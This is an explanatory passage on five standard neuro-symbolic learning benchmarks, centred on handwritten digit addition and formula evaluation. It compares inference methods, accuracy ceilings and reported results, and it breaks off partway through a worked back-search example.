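# Five standard benchmarks for neuro-symbolic learning: digit sums, handwritten formulas, CLUTRR, CLEVR and leaf classification

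## What is a neuro-symbolic learner, and what do the five benchmarks share?

A neuro-symbolic learner is a system that joins a neural network to a program. The network, or perception model, turns raw input such as a photograph or a paragraph of text into symbols, and the program computes an answer from those symbols. A symbol is a discrete value with an agreed meaning, such as the digit 3, the family relation "aunt" or the leaf shape "ovate". A person writes the program's rules beforehand, and training on examples changes only the perception model.

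Handwritten arithmetic shows the division of labour. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023), a paper on a programming language for neuro-symbolic systems, uses the formula 1 + 3 / 5 as an example. A network converts five small images into five characters, and an ordinary parser then computes 1.6 from them. The parser could not process pixels. A single network that went straight from pixels to 1.6 would have to learn arithmetic too, and it would leave no intermediate steps to inspect.

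Five tasks of this kind are common benchmarks: adding handwritten digits, evaluating handwritten formulas (HWF), inferring family relations from short stories (CLUTRR), answering questions about rendered scenes (CLEVR) and naming a plant from a picture of its leaf. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) used all five in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* and call them standard. The five tasks cover only part of neuro-symbolic AI, which also includes systems that fill gaps in knowledge bases or learn the rules themselves. In their overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) use the term "neuro-symbolic predictors" for the systems that these benchmarks test. These systems are given the rules at the start, and the difficulty lies in reading the input.

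### Why researchers wanted such tasks

In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) created the digit addition task to test perception and reasoning together. They used MNIST, a popular collection of labelled handwritten digit images, but trained on pairs of images labelled only with their sum. Their program contained the definition of addition, so the network only had to learn to recognize digits.

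For comparison, they trained an ordinary image classifier to sort pairs of images into the 19 possible sums. It learned more slowly and was less accurate in the end. The neuro-symbolic version, trained on single digits, could also add three-digit numbers after a small change to its program, with no further training of the digit reader. The ordinary classifier could not handle the longer input.

The benchmarks appeal to researchers because the reasoning is exact and can be written down in a few lines. If a system gets a sum wrong, the fault lies in the perception model or in the procedure that trained it from answers alone, not in the addition. This is less true of CLUTRR and the leaf task, where the hand-written rules have gaps. Learning from answers alone also has a practical motive, since in many applications the final answer is easy to record, but labelling everything in between would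 take a lot of human work.

### The common set-up

All five tasks have an input x, hidden symbols z, a fixed program S and an answer y, where S(z) = y. The training data contain x and y but not z. This is answer-only supervision, also called weak supervision or, in the Scallop paper, algorithmic supervision. Other names for the symbols include "concepts" and "worlds".

The perception model does not commit to one reading of the input. For each symbol it outputs a probability for every possible value, for instance ten probabilities for one digit image. The probability of an answer then follows, in the form that Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, give it:

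p(y | x) = sum, over all z with S(z) = y, of p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x) × … × p(zₘ | x)

Here z₁ to zₘ are the m symbols of one complete reading. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the symbols in each reading from which the program would compute y, then adds up the products. Multiplying treats the symbols as independent given the input, so the probabilities for image B stay the same whatever image A turns out to be.

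Training adjusts the network to make the correct answer more probable. Most methods minimise the negative logarithm of p(y | x), which is zero when the correct answer has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The program has no adjustable numbers, so only the network is trained. Because the formula consists only of sums and products of the network's outputs, it can be differentiated to find how much each output should rise or fall. Backpropagation and gradient descent then update the network's weights, as in ordinary neural network training.

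### Two digits that add up to 7

Take two images, A and B, whose sum is 7. Eight pairs of digits qualify: 0 + 7, 1 + 6, 2 + 5, 3 + 4, 4 + 3, 5 + 2, 6 + 1 and 7 + 0. Suppose that A really shows a 3 and B a 4, and that a half-trained network outputs these (invented) probabilities:

- Image A: 3 with probability 0.6, 5 with 0.3, 8 with 0.1, every other digit 0.
- Image B: 4 with probability 0.5, 9 with 0.4, 2 with 0.1, every other digit 0.

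Six of the eight digit pairs that sum to 7 include a digit with probability zero, so their probability is zero. The other two are 3 + 4, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and 5 + 2, with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. So p(7) = 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) show in *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* that training then strengthens each reading that yields the right answer in proportion to its share of the total probability of all such readings. Readings that yield a wrong answer get no weight. Here 3 + 4 gets 0.30 / 0.33, or about 91 per cent, of the weight, and 5 + 2 gets the other 9 per cent.

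With the output layer that most classifiers use, the push on a digit's score equals this share minus the digit's current probability. For image A, the digit 3 gets 0.91 − 0.60 = +0.31. The digit 5 gets 0.09 − 0.30 = −0.21, so its score falls even though it can be part of a correct sum. The 8 gets −0.10. For image B, the 4 gets +0.41, the 9 gets −0.40 and the 2 gets −0.01. The network moves towards the true digits without being given their labels.

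If the network had instead started with 5 at 0.6 and 3 at 0.3 for image A, and with 2 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.1 for image B, p(7) would again be 0.33, and training would strengthen 5 + 2 just as much. This example alone can't distinguish 3 + 4 from 5 + 2, so other training pairs have to. Some pairs are more informative than others. For example, a sum of 0 fits only 0 + 0, so it works as a direct label for both images.

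The example also shows a limitation of the independence assumption. Suppose the network should give 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 a probability of one half each. Independent probabilities cannot express that. With 3 and 5 at 0.5 each for image A, and 4 and 2 at 0.5 each for image B, the readings 3 + 2 and 5 + 4 also receive a quarter each, and p(7) is only 0.5. It can reach 1 only if the network gives all the probability to a single pair. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that an independent model that minimises the loss must fix enough symbols with certainty to guarantee the answer, which biases it towards overconfidence. They also show that for digit addition the best solutions are isolated points, with no path of equally good solutions between them, which makes training harder.

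How much this matters depends on the input. A clearly written 3 is a 3 regardless of the digits next to it, so independent probabilities can correctly describe the digits in clean images. According to *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), the deciding factor is whether the input fully determines the symbols. It often doesn't, for example when something blocks part of a self-driving car's view. Even when independent probabilities could represent the right symbols, training may still produce the wrong ones.

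### How the main methods handle the sum

A computer can easily check eight pairs, but the number of readings grows fast. In *DOLPHIN*, Naik, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that Sum-N, the task of adding N single digits, has 10ᴺ possible readings and only 9N + 1 possible answers. The difficulty grows even faster in Add-N, a variant that adds two numbers of N digits each. In *A-NeSI*, van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) count 6 ways to reach 13 with two single digits and 64 ways to reach 135 with two two-digit numbers, with roughly a tenfold increase for every further digit. At 15 digits per number, a method that enumerated them would have to go through about 10¹⁵ readings for each training example. Much of the research on these benchmarks is about avoiding that enumeration.

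Exact inference still computes the full sum, but tries to organise it efficiently. DeepProbLog turns the program and the query into a logical formula, then compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes p(y | x) and its derivatives. The circuit can become enormous. DPNL, a recent exact method, doesn't build a circuit. It fixes one symbol at a time and checks whether the remaining symbols can still change the outcome. For example, once it fixes image A's digit as 8, no digit in image B can bring the sum to 7, so the search discards ten pairs in one step.

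Scallop reduces computation by keeping only the k most likely proofs of each answer, where a proof is one way of deriving the answer from the symbols. With k = 1, it would keep only 3 + 4 in the example above and compute 0.30, while the exact value is 0.33. Scallop uses k = 1 by default, and its developers report that this setting works best for many applications. The weakness, as Valentin and colleagues note, is that k limits the number of proofs but not the error, which depends on how probable the discarded proofs were.

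A-NeSI replaces the sum with a learned surrogate, a second neural network that estimates p(y | x) from the perception model's probabilities. The surrogate's training data is easy to generate because the method makes up sets of probabilities, draws symbols from them and runs the program to get the matching answers. The perception model then trains through the surrogate, so inaccurate estimates from the surrogate give it a poor training signal.

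Sampling methods try only some of the readings. REINFORCE, a general technique from reinforcement learning, draws readings at random from the network's probabilities, runs the program on each, and makes those that gave the right answer more likely. It is simple and correct on average, but its estimates vary a lot from one draw to the next. *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (De Smet, Sansone and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2023) introduced IndeCateR, which reduces that variation. It takes one symbol at a time, goes through all its values, and samples only the other symbols. This takes more runs of the program, up to 20 for two digits with a single sample per digit.

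ISED, from *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024), also samples, but it uses the samples to build a partial version of the exact sum. If the draws for the images above are 3 + 4, 5 + 2 and 3 + 9, ISED gives the answer 7 a weight of 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33 and the answer 12 a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It rescales these weights and trains the network to favour 7 over 12. REINFORCE would reward 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 and ignore 3 + 9. Solko-Breslin and colleagues argue that REINFORCE's signal is weaker because it adds up a separate term for every digit. The total would be the same if 3 + 2 and 5 + 4 had been rewarded instead.

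The remaining family searches for a corrected reading. In back-search, which Li and colleagues developed for handwritten formulas and CLEVR, the program first runs on the network's best guess. If the answer is wrong, the method works backwards from the right answer to find the most plausible one-symbol change that would produce it, then trains on the corrected reading as if it were a label. Given the guess 3 + 9 and the target 7, it would replace the 9 with a 4, since no digit in place of the 3 would work. A longer version of the search combines a series of these corrections with random changes to sample from the readings that fit the answer. Abductive learning uses a similar idea, which Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) applied to handwritten equations in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*. Their system repeatedly blanks out some of the network's outputs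 until it finds a hypothesis consistent with the data.

These families also differ in what kind of program they accept. DeepProbLog and Scallop need the rules in a logic programming language, because they have to follow each step of the derivation. REINFORCE, IndeCateR and ISED only need to run the program, so it can be a few lines of Python or even a call to a language model.

### Right answers and right symbols

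A neuro-symbolic learner can be scored on answer accuracy, the share of test examples whose final answer is right, or on symbol accuracy, the share of individual symbols that the perception model gets right. Papers on these benchmarks mostly report answer accuracy, since the systems are trained to produce correct final answers.

Answer accuracy tends to be lower than symbol accuracy when a task combines many symbols, because one misread digit is usually enough to make a sum wrong. If a perception model reads 98 per cent of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all five digits of a Sum-5 example right only about 90 per cent of the time. Answer accuracy can also be higher, because misread symbols can still give the right answer, as when a system reads 3 + 4 as 5 + 2.

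Chance cancellations like this are rare in a well-trained system. Consistent ones are a bigger worry. Marconato and colleagues call them reasoning shortcuts, meaning wrong readings of the input that still give right answers on the training data. In their addition example, the programmer names one group of symbols "left digit" and another "right digit", but a network that sees both images at once may swap them. Every sum is still right, even though the symbols don't mean what their names suggest. Answer accuracy on similar test data cannot reveal this, so detecting it requires comparing the network's symbols with the true ones.

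### The five tasks side by side

Four of the five benchmarks come with true symbols, which training normally withholds and which researchers can bring back for testing.

| Benchmark | Input (x) | Symbols (z) | Program (S) | Answer (y) | True symbols for checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition (Sum-N, Add-N) | Images of handwritten digits | One digit from 0 to 9 per image | Addition | The sum | Yes, from the MNIST labels |
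| Handwritten formulas (HWF) | Images of digits and operators, up to seven in a row | A digit or one of +, −, ×, ÷ per image | Parse the formula and evaluate it | A number, often a fraction | Yes, the written formula |
| CLUTRR | A short story about a family and a question about two of its members | The relations that the story states, such as "son" or "sister" | Rules for combining relations, such as "a father's mother is a grandmother" | The relation between the two people | Yes, the stated relations |
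| CLEVR | A rendered image of simple objects and a question about it | Shape, size, colour and material of each object | The steps of the question, carried out on the list of objects | A word or a number | Yes, the description of the scene |
| Leaf classification | A picture of one leaf | Margin (6 values), shape (5) and texture (4) | A decision tree | One of 11 plant species | No |

The missing labels for leaves make it hard to check whether a trained system has read the leaves correctly. Stein and colleagues had to pay ten people to judge this from the pictures, and those people barely agreed with one another on texture.

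The row for CLEVR describes only one way to set up the task. Stein and colleagues treat the objects' properties as the hidden symbols. In Li and colleagues' back-search experiments, the hidden part is the sequence of steps needed to answer the question, which the network has to infer from its wording. Two papers can therefore both report answer accuracy on CLEVR even though their networks learn to infer different things.

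The tasks also differ in how many readings a method has to consider. A leaf has a fixed maximum of 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations of features, and the decision tree can often identify the species without using all three features. A sum of ten digits has ten billion readings. An approximation that is needed to get any result on long sums helps much less on leaves, where a computer can check every combination.

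## What does adding handwritten digits test?

Digit addition is the simplest of the five benchmarks, and researchers use it mainly to test how large a problem a method can handle. The images come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of one handwritten digit, with a label from 0 to 9. They are easy to classify, and a small convolutional network trained on the labels gets about 99 per cent of the test images right.

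### Sum-N and Add-N

Two different tasks are called digit addition. Given images of 2, 8, 3 and 5, the learner in Sum-4 adds the four single digits, so the answer is 18. In Add-2, the first two images form the number 28 and the last two form 35, so the answer is 63.

Both tasks allow 10,000 readings of the four images. In Sum-4, 670 of these add up to 18, but in Add-2 only 64 give 63, from 00 + 63 and 01 + 62 up to 63 + 00. In general, Add-N has 10²ᴺ readings and 2 × 10ᴺ − 1 possible answers, while Sum-N has 10ᴺ readings and 9N + 1 possible answers. For the same number of images, an Add-N answer narrows down the digits much more, except with two images, where Sum-2 and Add-1 are the same task. N is easy to misread when comparing papers, since Add-15 involves 30 images and Add-500 involves 1,000.

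The data sets differ too. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual method for Add-N. Each example uses 2N consecutive MNIST images, split into two numbers, with the sum computed from the labels. Each image is used only once, which leaves 60,000/2N examples for training and 10,000/2N for testing. For Sum-N, *CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,000 training sums and 1,000 test sums for every N.

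| Task | Images per example | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-1 | 2 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Add-4 | 8 | 7,500 | 1,250 |
| Add-15 | 30 | 2,000 | 333 |
| Add-100 | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| Add-500 | 1,000 | 60 | 10 |
| Sum-N | N | 5,000 | 1,000 |

As N grows in Add-N, the same training images come with fewer answers. In Sum-N, the number of answers stays the same and the images repeat. For example, 5,000 sums of 1,024 digits need 5.12 million images, so each MNIST training image appears about 85 times. Add-N's test sets are also small when N is large, which makes those scores very imprecise.

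### Easy perception, hard inference

The perception model reads one image at a time and chooses among ten digits, whether the task is Add-1 or Add-500, so a longer sum doesn't make any single image harder to read. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.9, 95.6, 94.2 and 91.8 per cent of answers correct on Add-1 to Add-4 with exact inference. If misreadings are independent, all four scores correspond to a digit accuracy of about 99 per cent. The paper attributes the decline to compounding digit errors.

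An ordinary network trained to predict the sum directly from the images did about as well on Add-1, with 97.5 per cent, but fell to 79.4 per cent on Add-2, 1.0 on Add-3 and zero on Add-4. Adding the rules of addition as a penalty during training hardly helped; the score on Add-3 was 1.9 per cent. The advantage came from having the program compute the sum. With the penalty, the network still has to produce the sum itself, and is only discouraged from giving sums that don't match its digits.

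Working out which readings fit the sum is the hard part. In the same experiments, exact inference with the original program for addition took about half a microsecond per example on Add-1 and 0.054 seconds on Add-4, an increase of nearly 100,000 times. Sum-N also becomes harder to compute as N grows. Naik and colleagues report that Scallop needed about 15 minutes to train on Sum-5, one hour on Sum-10 and two hours on Sum-15. Logic Tensor Networks, a system that holds all the combinations of symbols in the graphics card's memory, learned Sum-5 in about 90 seconds but ran out of memory on Sum-10, which has 100,000 times as many combinations.

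Some of the slowness in older results comes from the software. Derkinderen and colleagues' reimplementation of DeepProbLog ran about 850 times faster on Add-2 without a graphics card, largely because the original handles examples one by one.

### How carrying makes addition easier

The pen-and-paper method of adding in columns removes most of the difficulty in Add-N. Consider 63 again. Its last digit is 3, so the two units digits must add up to either 3 or 13. If they add up to 3, nothing carries over and the tens digits must add up to 6. If they add up to 13, a 1 carries over and the tens digits must add up to 5. Therefore:

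p(63) = p(units make 3) × p(tens make 6) + p(units make 13) × p(tens make 5)

Four pairs of digits add up to 3, seven to 6, six to 13 and six to 5. The computation goes through these 23 pairs of digits, while plain enumeration would go through 64 pairs of numbers. It still accounts for all the pairs of numbers, since 4 × 7 + 6 × 6 = 64. Each further column adds at most 100 pairs of digits, each with two possible carries, so the work grows in proportion to N. With 15 digits per number, the computation takes at most 3,000 steps, and the result is still exact.

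Derkinderen and colleagues ran both versions of the program. With carrying, the time per batch rose only from 5.2 milliseconds on Add-1 to 6.1 milliseconds on Add-10. They warn that results from the two encodings are not directly comparable, and that most problems do not allow this kind of reduction.

Sum-N has no columns, but a program can keep a running total instead. After three digits, it needs only the probability of each total from 0 to 27, not which digits produced it. Sum-4 then takes 570 combinations of a total and a digit, compared with 10,000 possible readings of the four digits. Sum-1024 takes about 47 million, which a modern computer can handle, compared with 10¹⁰²⁴. Naik and colleagues' program for Sum-N works this way.

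So the huge numbers that papers quote for these tasks describe how much computation a method needs if it ignores the structure of addition. Whether a method can use that structure often depends on how its developers wrote the program. DeepSoftLog, a logic programming system, uses a hand-designed carry rule for Add-N and got 77.1 per cent on Add-15, a score that Jiao and colleagues quote. The carry rule doesn't apply directly to Sum-N. When Choi and colleagues ran DeepSoftLog on Sum-16, which has about half as many images, it got 2.2 per cent. A high score at large N can therefore reflect a good encoding of addition more than a good general method of inference.

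### The ceiling on accuracy

Even with perfect inference, a method's accuracy depends on its digit reader. If the reader gets each digit right with probability q and its errors are independent, the chance of reading all 2N digits in an Add-N example correctly is q²ᴺ. With q = 0.99, this is about 0.98 for Add-1, 0.92 for Add-4, 0.74 for Add-15 and 0.13 for Add-100. A system that has learned all it can from the task may therefore score only 74 per cent on Add-15.

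Papers often print such a ceiling as a reference, but with different values of q. Choi and colleagues use 0.99, Jiao and colleagues use 0.9907, and *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) uses 0.995. For Add-15, these values give ceilings of roughly 74, 76 and 86 per cent, so a method that gets 77 per cent would be above the first two and well below the third.

Long additions also magnify small differences in digit recognition. Jiao and colleagues' DeepProofLog scored 80.8 per cent on Add-15, 3.7 points more than DeepSoftLog. By the formula, these scores correspond to digit accuracies of about 99.3 and 99.1 per cent. Part of the gap could be luck, because there were only 333 test sums.

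The ceiling is approximate because errors can cancel. If a system reads 28 + 35 as 25 + 38, it still answers 63. In Add-N, this normally takes two misreadings in the same column that offset each other exactly, which is rare. In Sum-N, misreadings of any two digits can offset each other. With 1,024 images, Add-512 has 512 pairs that share a column, while Sum-1024 has 523,776 pairs that could cancel.

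For very long sums, most correct answers come from misreadings that cancel out. At a digit accuracy of 98.7 per cent, which Konathala and colleagues measured on Sum-256, a system would misread about 13 of 1,024 digits. The chance that it misreads none is less than one in half a million. But if a typical misreading is off by about 4, the errors in the total have a spread of roughly 4 × √13, or 14, and a bell curve of that width gives a nearly 3 per cent chance that they cancel exactly. In their experiments, CTSketch got 2.3 per cent of Sum-1024 answers right, close to this rough estimate. At that length, answer accuracy is a poor guide to how well a system has learned to read digits, and symbol accuracy is a much better one.

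### How far methods have scaled

In 2018, Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on pairs of single digits. Its original software is slow on longer numbers, taking about 0.13 seconds per example on Add-3 when Derkinderen and colleagues timed it. Van Krieken and colleagues reached Add-15 with A-NeSI. Since 2025, several systems have handled numbers with hundreds of digits.

CTSketch, one of them, breaks the program into a tree of smaller programs, which the user has to design by hand. For Sum-4, the first layer adds two pairs of digits and the second adds the two results. CTSketch turns each small program into a table of inputs and outputs, then compresses the table into a "sketch", a product of smaller tables. For Sum-1024, the last table has 4,609 rows and 4,609 columns. Addition compresses extremely well because each entry is the row's value plus the column's value, so two lists of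 numbers can reproduce the whole table. A less regular program may need a much larger sketch.

Choi and colleagues compared CTSketch with five other methods under answer-only supervision. The table gives the percentage of correct sums.

| Method | Sum-4 | Sum-16 | Sum-64 | Sum-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop | 88.9 | 8.4 | timed out | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 94.1 | 2.2 | timed out | timed out |
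| A-NeSI | 93.5 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| ISED | 90.8 | 73.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| IndeCateR | 92.6 | 83.0 | 44.4 | 0.5 |
| CTSketch | 92.2 | 83.8 | 47.1 | 7.8 |
| Ceiling for q = 0.99 | 96.1 | 85.1 | 52.6 | 7.6 |

On Sum-4 the methods score similarly, and CTSketch is not among the best three. The differences are larger on longer sums. IndeCateR, which only samples readings, does almost as well as CTSketch up to Sum-64, but then its accuracy collapses. CTSketch stays near the highest score its digit accuracy allows at every length, so its low score on Sum-256 mostly reflects the occasional misread digit. The CTSketch paper also states that the method can "solve the task of adding one thousand handwritten digits". That can't mean getting most of the sums right, because a reader with 99 per cent digit accuracy would read all 1,024 digits correctly only about 0.003 per cent of the time.

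DeepProofLog made similar progress on Add-N. It treats a proof as a series of decisions, and a neural network gives the probability of each one. For addition, each step handles one column and passes a carry to the next. Addition has few enough intermediate states that the system can compute the probabilities exactly with dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the result. When there are too many states, it samples proofs and learns from the ones that succeed.

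Jiao and colleagues tested both versions with answer-only supervision and a 24-hour limit. The table shows accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, training time in minutes.

| Method | Add-4 | Add-15 | Add-100 | Add-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProofLog, exact | 94.0 (25) | 80.8 (42) | 37.8 (106) | 6.0 (469) |
| DeepProofLog, sampling | 93.5 (26) | 76.9 (50) | 0.0 (283) | 0.0 (865) |
| DeepSoftLog | 93.5 (880) | 77.1 (1,325) | timed out | timed out |
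| A-NeSI | 92.6 (70) | 75.9 (917) | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop | 92.3 (74) | timed out | timed out | timed out |

The speed-up over DeepSoftLog is about 32 times on Add-15, but this figure is based on estimated times. The authors timed one pass through the data on a laptop and multiplied by the number of passes training needed. For DeepSoftLog and A-NeSI, they used the best accuracies others had reported, and A-NeSI's scores vary from paper to paper.

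Comparing the two versions of DeepProofLog shows how much the column-by-column computation contributes. They perform similarly on Add-4, but on Add-100 the exact version scores 37.8 per cent and the sampling version scores 0. Jiao and colleagues explain that the sampling version converges on a poor solution because there are too many combinations to search.

The result on Add-500 is hard to interpret because the test set, if built by the usual recipe, has only ten sums. The reported accuracy is 6.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.9 over five runs, which is exactly what would result if three runs had one sum right and two had none. The reference accuracy for a 99.07 per cent digit reader is 0.009 per cent, so even three right answers are more than such a reader would be expected to produce. This suggests a better digit reader, but three answers are too few to estimate how much better.

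### Results with labelled digits

CASPER, from November 2026, goes up to Sum-1024 and Add-256. It is a layer on top of a neural network that forces the network's predictions to obey a rule. For Sum-N, the network predicts every digit, and a separate part of it predicts the total. CASPER goes through these predictions in order, keeping the most probable value for each if it is compatible with the values already fixed. Otherwise, it moves the most probable compatible value to the top. The final digits and total therefore always agree, though both can still be wrong.

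Konathala and colleagues trained every method in this comparison with full supervision, meaning that the digit labels were available during training. This differs from the tests above because learning to read MNIST digits from labels is ordinary image classification, and the methods largely avoid the difficulty of inferring the digits from their sum. The results mainly show how well each method combines digits once it can read them, and how long that takes.

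On Sum-N, CASPER got 84.5 per cent for 16 digits, 52.9 for 64, 11.8 for 256 and 2.4 for 1,024. CTSketch got 82.4, 51.7, 8.4 and 2.3. Both took about 240 seconds for one pass through the Sum-1024 training data, while A-NeSI took 996 seconds and got 2.0 per cent. The three exact methods in the comparison, including DeepProbLog, handled Sum-2 but exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example on Sum-16.

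CASPER's guarantee that digits and totals agree matters less on this task than it might seem. CTSketch, Scallop, DeepSoftLog and DeepProbLog add up their most probable digits with ordinary arithmetic, so their digits and totals always agree too. The network underneath CASPER instead learns to predict the total, and does so very poorly. In an additional test on Sum-16, it read 98.8 per cent of the digits correctly but got only 4.3 per cent of the totals right. Applying CASPER at test time raised the share of correct totals to 84.0 per cent, about what adding up the predicted digits would achieve.

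Results on Add-N again depend heavily on the encoding. DeepSoftLog, with its carry rule, led on Add-100 with 28.0 per cent, against 13.8 for CASPER and 8.5 for CTSketch, which also worked column by column. DeepSoftLog timed out on Add-256, where CASPER got 0.6 per cent and CTSketch got zero.

A comparison with Choi and colleagues' results indicates how much the digit labels help. They make almost no difference to CTSketch, which got 83.8 per cent on Sum-16 without them and 82.4 per cent with them. Scallop's accuracy rose from 8.4 to 81.7 per cent. The two papers may have used different settings, but the size of the change suggests that Scallop's difficulty with Sum-16 is in learning the digits from the sums, since its program adds 16 digits correctly once the network can recognise them. DeepSoftLog's result is harder to explain. It got only 5.5 per cent on Sum-16 even with labels, which implies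 a digit accuracy of roughly 83 per cent. An ordinary classifier does far better, so something probably went wrong in training this baseline.

### Playing cards instead of digits

A common complaint about digit addition is that the digits are too easy to recognize. Rader and Russo (2026), in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, object that existing neuro-symbolic data sets have simple inputs and few symbols. MNIST has tiny images and only ten symbols. In June 2026 they proposed a harder set of card-arithmetic tasks, which use real photographs of playing cards, shrunk to 174 by 274 pixels, and have 52 symbols, one for each card.

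The learner sees two, three or four cards and must predict the total of their values. Ranks run from 2 to 14. In Card sum, a card's value is its rank plus 0, 13, 26 or 39, depending on the suit, so every card has a different value. In Card prodsum, the value is the rank times 1, 2, 3 or 4, again depending on the suit, so some cards share a value. For example, the 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades are both worth 6.

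Rader and Russo tested NeurASP, an older system that lists every reading compatible with the answer and rewards the network for all of them. With four cards, there are on average about 40,000 such readings in Card sum and 59,000 in Card prodsum. The original software would have needed more than 100 days to train on four-card Card sum, while their version took just under 18 hours. Their version is faster partly because it lists the readings once for each distinct answer instead of once for each training example. In Add-1, this reduces the number of lists from 30,000 to 19.

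| Task | Answer accuracy (%) | Symbol accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Card sum, 2 cards | 97 | 98 |
| Card sum, 3 cards | 83 | 94 |
| Card sum, 4 cards | 60 | 86 |
| Card prodsum, 2 cards | 98 | 67 |
| Card prodsum, 3 cards | 90 | 66 |
| Card prodsum, 4 cards | 74 | 58 |

In Card sum, the perception model's accuracy falls from 98 to 86 per cent as the number of cards grows, and the results vary more from run to run. In Derkinderen and colleagues' digit experiments, digit accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent. Rader and Russo think that NeurASP gets stuck in poor solutions because the network can reduce its loss on an example by settling on any reading that gives the right total. Card sum therefore tests whether a method can still learn to read symbols when there are many of them and little information about each one, which short digit sums barely test.

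Card prodsum goes wrong in another way. With two cards, the network gets 98 per cent of the totals right but only 67 per cent of the cards. The totals don't distinguish cards of equal value, so the network confuses them or merges them into one. The 52 cards have only 34 different values. If the network gets one card right for each value, its symbol accuracy is 34/52, or 65 per cent, close to the measured result. Getting the right totals from misidentified cards is a reasoning shortcut, and digit addition provably has none when training covers the full range of digit pairs.

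The cards make perception harder, but the reasoning is still addition. A running total would work here as it does for digits, and would need only about 16,000 combinations to cover every possible total of four cards. It is also too early to rank methods by these tasks, because Rader and Russo compared NeurASP's accuracy with that of only one other system, Embed2Sym. Embed2Sym groups similar images into clusters, then searches for the best way to match clusters to symbols. With 52 clusters, it did not finish any of the card tasks within 24 hours.

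## What does evaluating handwritten formulas test?

In the handwritten formula task, HWF, the perception model has to read operators as well as digits, whereas in digit addition the operator is always a plus. The input is a row of images, such as 2, +, 3, × and 4, and the label is the numerical result, here 14. The individual images have no labels during training, so the model has to learn to recognize 14 different symbols from results alone.

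### How the data set was built

Li and colleagues introduced HWF in 2020, in the same paper as back-search. They took images of handwritten symbols from CROHME 2019, a competition on recognising handwritten mathematics, and kept the ten digits and the operators +, −, × and ÷. They put 80 per cent of the images in a training pool and 20 per cent in a test pool. They then generated random formulas from a small grammar and gave each symbol a random image from the appropriate pool. The test images are therefore all new, but a test formula may also appear in training, since there are, for example, only ten formulas of length 1.

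In the grammar, an expression is a series of terms joined by + or −, and a term is a series of digits joined by × or ÷. Multiplication and division therefore take precedence. The grammar doesn't allow brackets, negative signs or multi-digit numbers, so every formula has an odd number of symbols. According to Solko-Breslin and colleagues, no formula divides by zero.

| Length | Example | Training formulas | Test formulas |
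|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 7 ÷ 2 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 2 + 3 × 4 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 7 | 8 − 6 ÷ 3 × 5 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

The average formula has 5.6 symbols. Each image already contains exactly one symbol, so the perception model only has to sort single images into 14 classes.

### What is harder than in digit sums

A program for Sum-N can keep a running total. That doesn't work for 2 + 3 × 4, because the program can't add the 3 until it has read the next symbol. It has to keep two numbers, the finished part of the sum and the term in progress, and both can take many values.

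Division adds to the number of possible answers. Two digits have 19 possible sums, while a formula of length 3 has 95 possible results, 46 of which are fractions. An ordinary classifier for digit sums would have one output for every possible answer, but this becomes impractical for longer formulas.

The same result can also come from very different formulas. If a formula of length 3 equals 4, there are 16 possibilities:

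| Operator | Formulas that equal 4 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| + | 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 2 + 2, 3 + 1, 4 + 0 | 5 |
| − | 4 − 0, 5 − 1, 6 − 2, 7 − 3, 8 − 4, 9 − 5 | 6 |
| × | 1 × 4, 2 × 2, 4 × 1 | 3 |
| ÷ | 4 ÷ 1, 8 ÷ 2 | 2 |

If the operator were known to be a plus, only the first five would remain. Every digit appears somewhere in the table, so the result 4 alone doesn't rule out any digit.

Some results are much more informative than others. Only 7 ÷ 8 gives 0.875, so that result determines the labels of all three images. A result of 0 fits 39 formulas, a tenth of the valid ones, because it can come from subtracting a digit from itself, multiplying by 0 or dividing 0 by another digit. In digit addition, by contrast, a sum of 0 identifies every digit.

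### Back-search on one misread formula

Suppose the images show 2 + 3 × 4, so the label is 14, but the network mistakes the 4 for a 9. Back-search corrects the reading in five steps.

1. **Parse.** The network gives every image a probability for each of the 14 symbols. A parser then finds the most probable sequence that the grammar allows. Even if the network thought the plus sign looked more like a 4, the parser would choose an operator, because 2 4 3 × 9 is not a valid formula. Here it returns 2 + 3 × 9 as a tree, with the plus at the top joining the 2 to the product 3 × 9.
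2. **Compare.** A calculator evaluates the tree and gets 29, but the label is 14.
3. **Pass the needed value down.** The product is 27, so the 2 would have to become −13, which is not a digit. Replacing the plus with another operator doesn't give 14 either. That leaves the product, which would have to be 12. The search now asks how 3 × 9 could become 12. Changing the 3 won't work, but there are two other options: 3 × 4 and 3 + 9.
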